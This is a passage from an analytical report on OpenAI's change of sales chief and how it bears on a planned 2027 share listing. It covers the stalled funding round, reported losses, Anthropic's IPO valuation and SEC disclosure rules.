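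The missed target is weak evidence against Rajic, even though OpenAI hired him partly to make its sales more predictable. It is not known who set the target, or when. He had been in the job only five weeks when the fourth quarter began, and a company-wide forecast also depends on consumers, advertising and the reception of the next model. A second large miss in mid-2027, particularly in sales to large businesses, would be much stronger evidence against him.

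OpenAI could measure Rajic's effect on revenue better than outsiders can. It could compare customers its sellers handle with similar businesses that signed up online, since both groups use the same models and face the same changes in list prices. Sellers probably get the more promising accounts, so faster growth among their customers would prove little by itself. But if the difference widened after Rajic's new staff had worked for a year, better selling would be the most likely reason.

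## Whether the change helps or harms the planned share sale

OpenAI now plans to go public in the first half of 2027, which may be before the salespeople Rajic is hiring have brought in much revenue. Whether replacing Dresser helps the share sale therefore depends heavily on when the sale happens.

### The move to 2027

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) explained that the company expected the filing to leak and preferred to announce it first. OpenAI had not chosen a date for the listing and warned that it "may be a while", because some of the company's plans would be easier to carry out while private.

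On 25 June The New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards going public in 2027, according to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. One of the main considerations was that SpaceX's shares had jumped after its IPO that month and then tumbled. In September Altman ruled out 2026, telling Fortune that it would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public with everything happening in AI safety. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, called this the first on-the-record confirmation. When asked on 4 November whether OpenAI could be ready in 2027, Brockman answered "I think so", according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI forecasts IPO in 2027 with corporate revenue on the rise* (2026). The first-half target comes from a Financial Times report of 1 December.

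OpenAI was already leaning towards a 2027 listing seven weeks before it replaced Dresser, so the change of sales chief did not cause the delay. The delay may have made the change easier, since a new sales chief would have longer to settle in before the listing.

### A funding round that investors resisted

OpenAI's March funding round valued the company at $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026). The company bought employees' shares at the same valuation in August. At the time, OpenAI was reportedly considering delaying its IPO to 2027 to wait for a $1 trillion valuation, according to The Next Web.

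*OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report based on six people familiar with the fundraising. In September, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, and it cut the target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026) reports that some investors reduced their commitments before a deadline at the end of October. By December, OpenAI had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time to supply the rest. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy clients had shown interest.

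Even the reduced valuation is 47% higher than March's. Investors were resisting a steep increase, and some might have accepted a smaller one. But OpenAI has already sold shares at $1.25 trillion, and listing for less would be embarrassing. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, calls this a "down-round trap" (a down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the previous one). Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI may have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improves.

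### Two figures for one loss

Reports put OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at either $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion, depending on whether they include share-based pay. The lower figure is an adjusted loss that excludes it, and appeared in documents that The Wall Street Journal saw and that Dina (2026) describes in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Share-based pay came to $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

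The $13.5 billion figure better measures what the business costs its owners, because new shares for employees dilute everyone else's stake. Neither figure measures how much cash OpenAI used up.

OpenAI's adjusted loss rose in the third quarter from $10.1 billion in the second, but revenue rose faster. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09.

Anthropic's operating loss for the same quarter was $567 million. Pejic correctly compares this with OpenAI's $13.5 billion loss when he says OpenAI lost 24 times as much. On the adjusted measure, Anthropic made a profit of about $2.5 billion, a 15% margin on revenue of almost $17 billion.

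### Anthropic's listing as a yardstick

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and began trading on the Nasdaq exchange the next day. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion and was above the range Anthropic had set, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. Reports of how much it raised vary because they include different things. These totals use the figures that Anthropic (2026) published when the sale closed:

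| What the total includes | Amount |
|---|---|
| 980 million shares in the main offering | $81.3 billion |
| Also 147 million shares that the banks had an option to buy | $93.5 billion |
| Also a private sale of shares to seven technology companies | $119.5 billion |

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) noted that the first total alone beat the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June. Pejic's total of $107 billion includes the private sale but leaves out the banks' option.

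Reuters reported in October that OpenAI was hurrying to close its funding round before Anthropic listed, to avoid direct comparison with Anthropic's accounts, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO*. OpenAI did not close the round in time. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the "biggest loser" from Anthropic's IPO, as quoted by Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*.

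At $83 a share, investors valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI's quarterly revenue of $10 billion equals $40 billion a year, so as a rough estimate, the same multiple would value it at about $880 billion, barely more than in March.

Two things would raise that estimate. Anthropic's shares passed $110 on 1 December, which implies a value of nearly $2 trillion and a multiple of about 29. At that multiple, OpenAI would be worth about $1.2 trillion, close to what it is asking. The companies also count partner sales differently. OpenAI once gave investors an annualised revenue figure of $70 billion, 40% higher than its usual one, mainly because of this difference. Adding 40% to OpenAI's revenue would also value it at about $1.2 trillion, even at the multiple implied by Anthropic's IPO price. However, OpenAI's far larger losses are a good reason for investors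 to pay a lower multiple than they pay for Anthropic.

### What public investors ask of a sales organisation

Public investors cannot inspect a company's sales pipeline, so they judge its sales organisation by results, especially by whether the company meets its own forecasts. Most large listed technology companies forecast the next quarter's revenue, and missing that forecast can do more harm than the revenue shortfall alone, because investors then trust the next forecast less.

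OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to Faisal. The 2026 figure is within reach, because OpenAI took in about $22.4 billion in the first nine months and would add $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter at its autumn pace of $50 billion a year. The 2027 figure is much harder to reach. Starting from that autumn pace, revenue would have to grow by about 11% every month in 2027, reaching an annualised total of about $175 billion by the end of the year. Revenue grew faster than that in the third quarter, but hardly at all in October and November.

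Investors also want existing customers to stay and spend more. Renewal rates show this for subscriptions, but customers who pay by usage have nothing to renew. For them, it is more useful to track the total spending of all customers who joined in the same quarter. If the businesses that joined in early 2026 spent $100 million in their first quarter and $150 million in the same quarter a year later, the group's spending has grown even if some of them have left.

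Sales costs should also fall relative to revenue as a company grows, but this matters less at OpenAI than at most software companies. Its third-quarter costs, including pay in shares, were about $23.5 billion. If each of its roughly 1,200 commercial staff cost $500,000 a year, they would account for $150 million a quarter, or less than 1% of the total. Even if Rajic halved the cost of the sales force, the loss would barely change. Cheaper computing, which he does not run, would reduce it far more.

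### What OpenAI would have to disclose

Under long-standing US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, OpenAI would almost certainly have to include Rajic in its registration statement. The SEC's definition of an executive officer includes people in charge of a principal function, such as sales. OpenAI would have to give Rajic's age, position and work history for the past five years.

The prospectus would not have to explain why Dresser left. But its section on pay covers the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other best-paid executives, plus up to two people who would have been among those three had they not left during the year. Lightcap, Simo or Dresser could therefore appear in it, along with any severance pay.

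Key-person risk is the danger that a company will suffer if it loses someone it depends on. SEC rules require a company to describe the important risks to its business, but they do not require a paragraph under that name. They also discourage warnings that would fit any company. Most technology companies warn that they might lose key staff. OpenAI could be more specific, because so many of its senior executives left in 2026.

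The rules on revenue measures would probably have a larger effect. A company that publishes an adjusted loss must give the standard figure at least as much prominence and show how it got from one to the other, so OpenAI would have to report the standard loss of $13.5 billion beside the adjusted loss of $10.9 billion. SEC guidance also asks companies to define measures such as annualised revenue, explain how they calculate them and disclose any change of method. OpenAI has declined to explain its calculation to reporters. Landymore, citing the Financial Times, writes that the opacity of its finances has frustrated investors too.

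Companies seldom include forecasts in a registration statement, partly because the legal protection for honest forecasts that turn out wrong has not traditionally covered IPOs. OpenAI's filing would show the public how much revenue the company earned under Rajic, but not whether he had met his targets. Existing investors who receive the company's internal forecasts could check, and so could analysts at the banks running the sale.

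### Time to build a record

Axios described OpenAI as retooling its leadership ahead of an expected IPO. By that account, August 2026 was a sensible time to replace the sales chief. Rajic would have most of a year to make forecasts more reliable, and he had worked at AppDynamics while it prepared for a listing. If OpenAI had replaced Dresser after the IPO instead, it might have had to announce the change within four business days, and the share price could have reacted.

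The argument is right that an early change is better than a late one, but it is less convincing about how much Rajic can achieve before the listing. If OpenAI listed in June 2027, its accounts would probably run to the end of March and cover only two full quarters under Rajic. OpenAI was already behind its revenue target in the first of them. Large deals take so long that his new hires would have added little revenue by then, so the figures in the filing would depend mostly on OpenAI's models, prices and existing customers.

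A listing at the end of 2027 would give Rajic four full quarters in the job and some deals closed by people he hired. But if OpenAI kept losing $10.9 billion a quarter before counting stock-based pay, two more quarters of losses would exceed the $20 billion it has been trying to raise.

### A short record as a risk

The Next Web took the opposite view in August. It called the timing "the problem" and argued that losing the person responsible for revenue was more serious than the other departures. Investors might reasonably want to ask the people who ran sales in early 2026 how they achieved their results, but Dresser, Lightcap, Zoph and Voss would not be there to answer.

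A new sales chief is a smaller drawback for the share sale than a new finance chief would be, because in most IPOs the chief executive and the finance chief give the main presentations to investors. Sarah Friar has remained finance chief throughout the change in sales leadership, and Estrada expects her to play a leading role in taking OpenAI public. If she stays, OpenAI would enter the sale with the same finance chief.

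The funding round offers some evidence that investors did not care much about the change of sales chief. Those who considered the round between September and December already knew that Dresser had gone. The reported reasons for their reluctance were the valuation, how fast OpenAI spends cash, its unclear accounts, Anthropic's listing and a wider fall in AI shares. None of the investors quoted mentioned the change, and nobody cited Rajic's arrival as a reason to invest. They may have discussed it privately, but one of them would probably have mentioned it if it had been a major worry.

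Investors may care more about whether OpenAI can win business customers. Pejic argues that OpenAI's key mistake was to put individual users first. He cites a Menlo Ventures estimate that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on language-model APIs, close to double OpenAI's share. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and the estimate leaves out subscriptions such as ChatGPT for Work. Still, if investors broadly agree with Pejic, a visible gain in business sales would help the listing more than keeping the same sales chief would have.

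The possible gain from better selling is large, but it is small compared with the uncertainty about OpenAI's value. If better selling added $1.3 billion to annual revenue, OpenAI would be worth about $29 billion more at 22 times revenue, the multiple investors paid for Anthropic. The gap between the $880 billion and $1.25 trillion valuations of OpenAI is $370 billion.

On this evidence, the change probably makes little difference to a listing in the first half of 2027 and helps somewhat if OpenAI waits longer. It would do real harm if Rajic also left before the sale, because OpenAI would have to introduce another sales chief to investors who had just learned about Rajic. If he is as likely to leave as the average sales chief, the chance that he leaves by June 2027 is a little under 30%.
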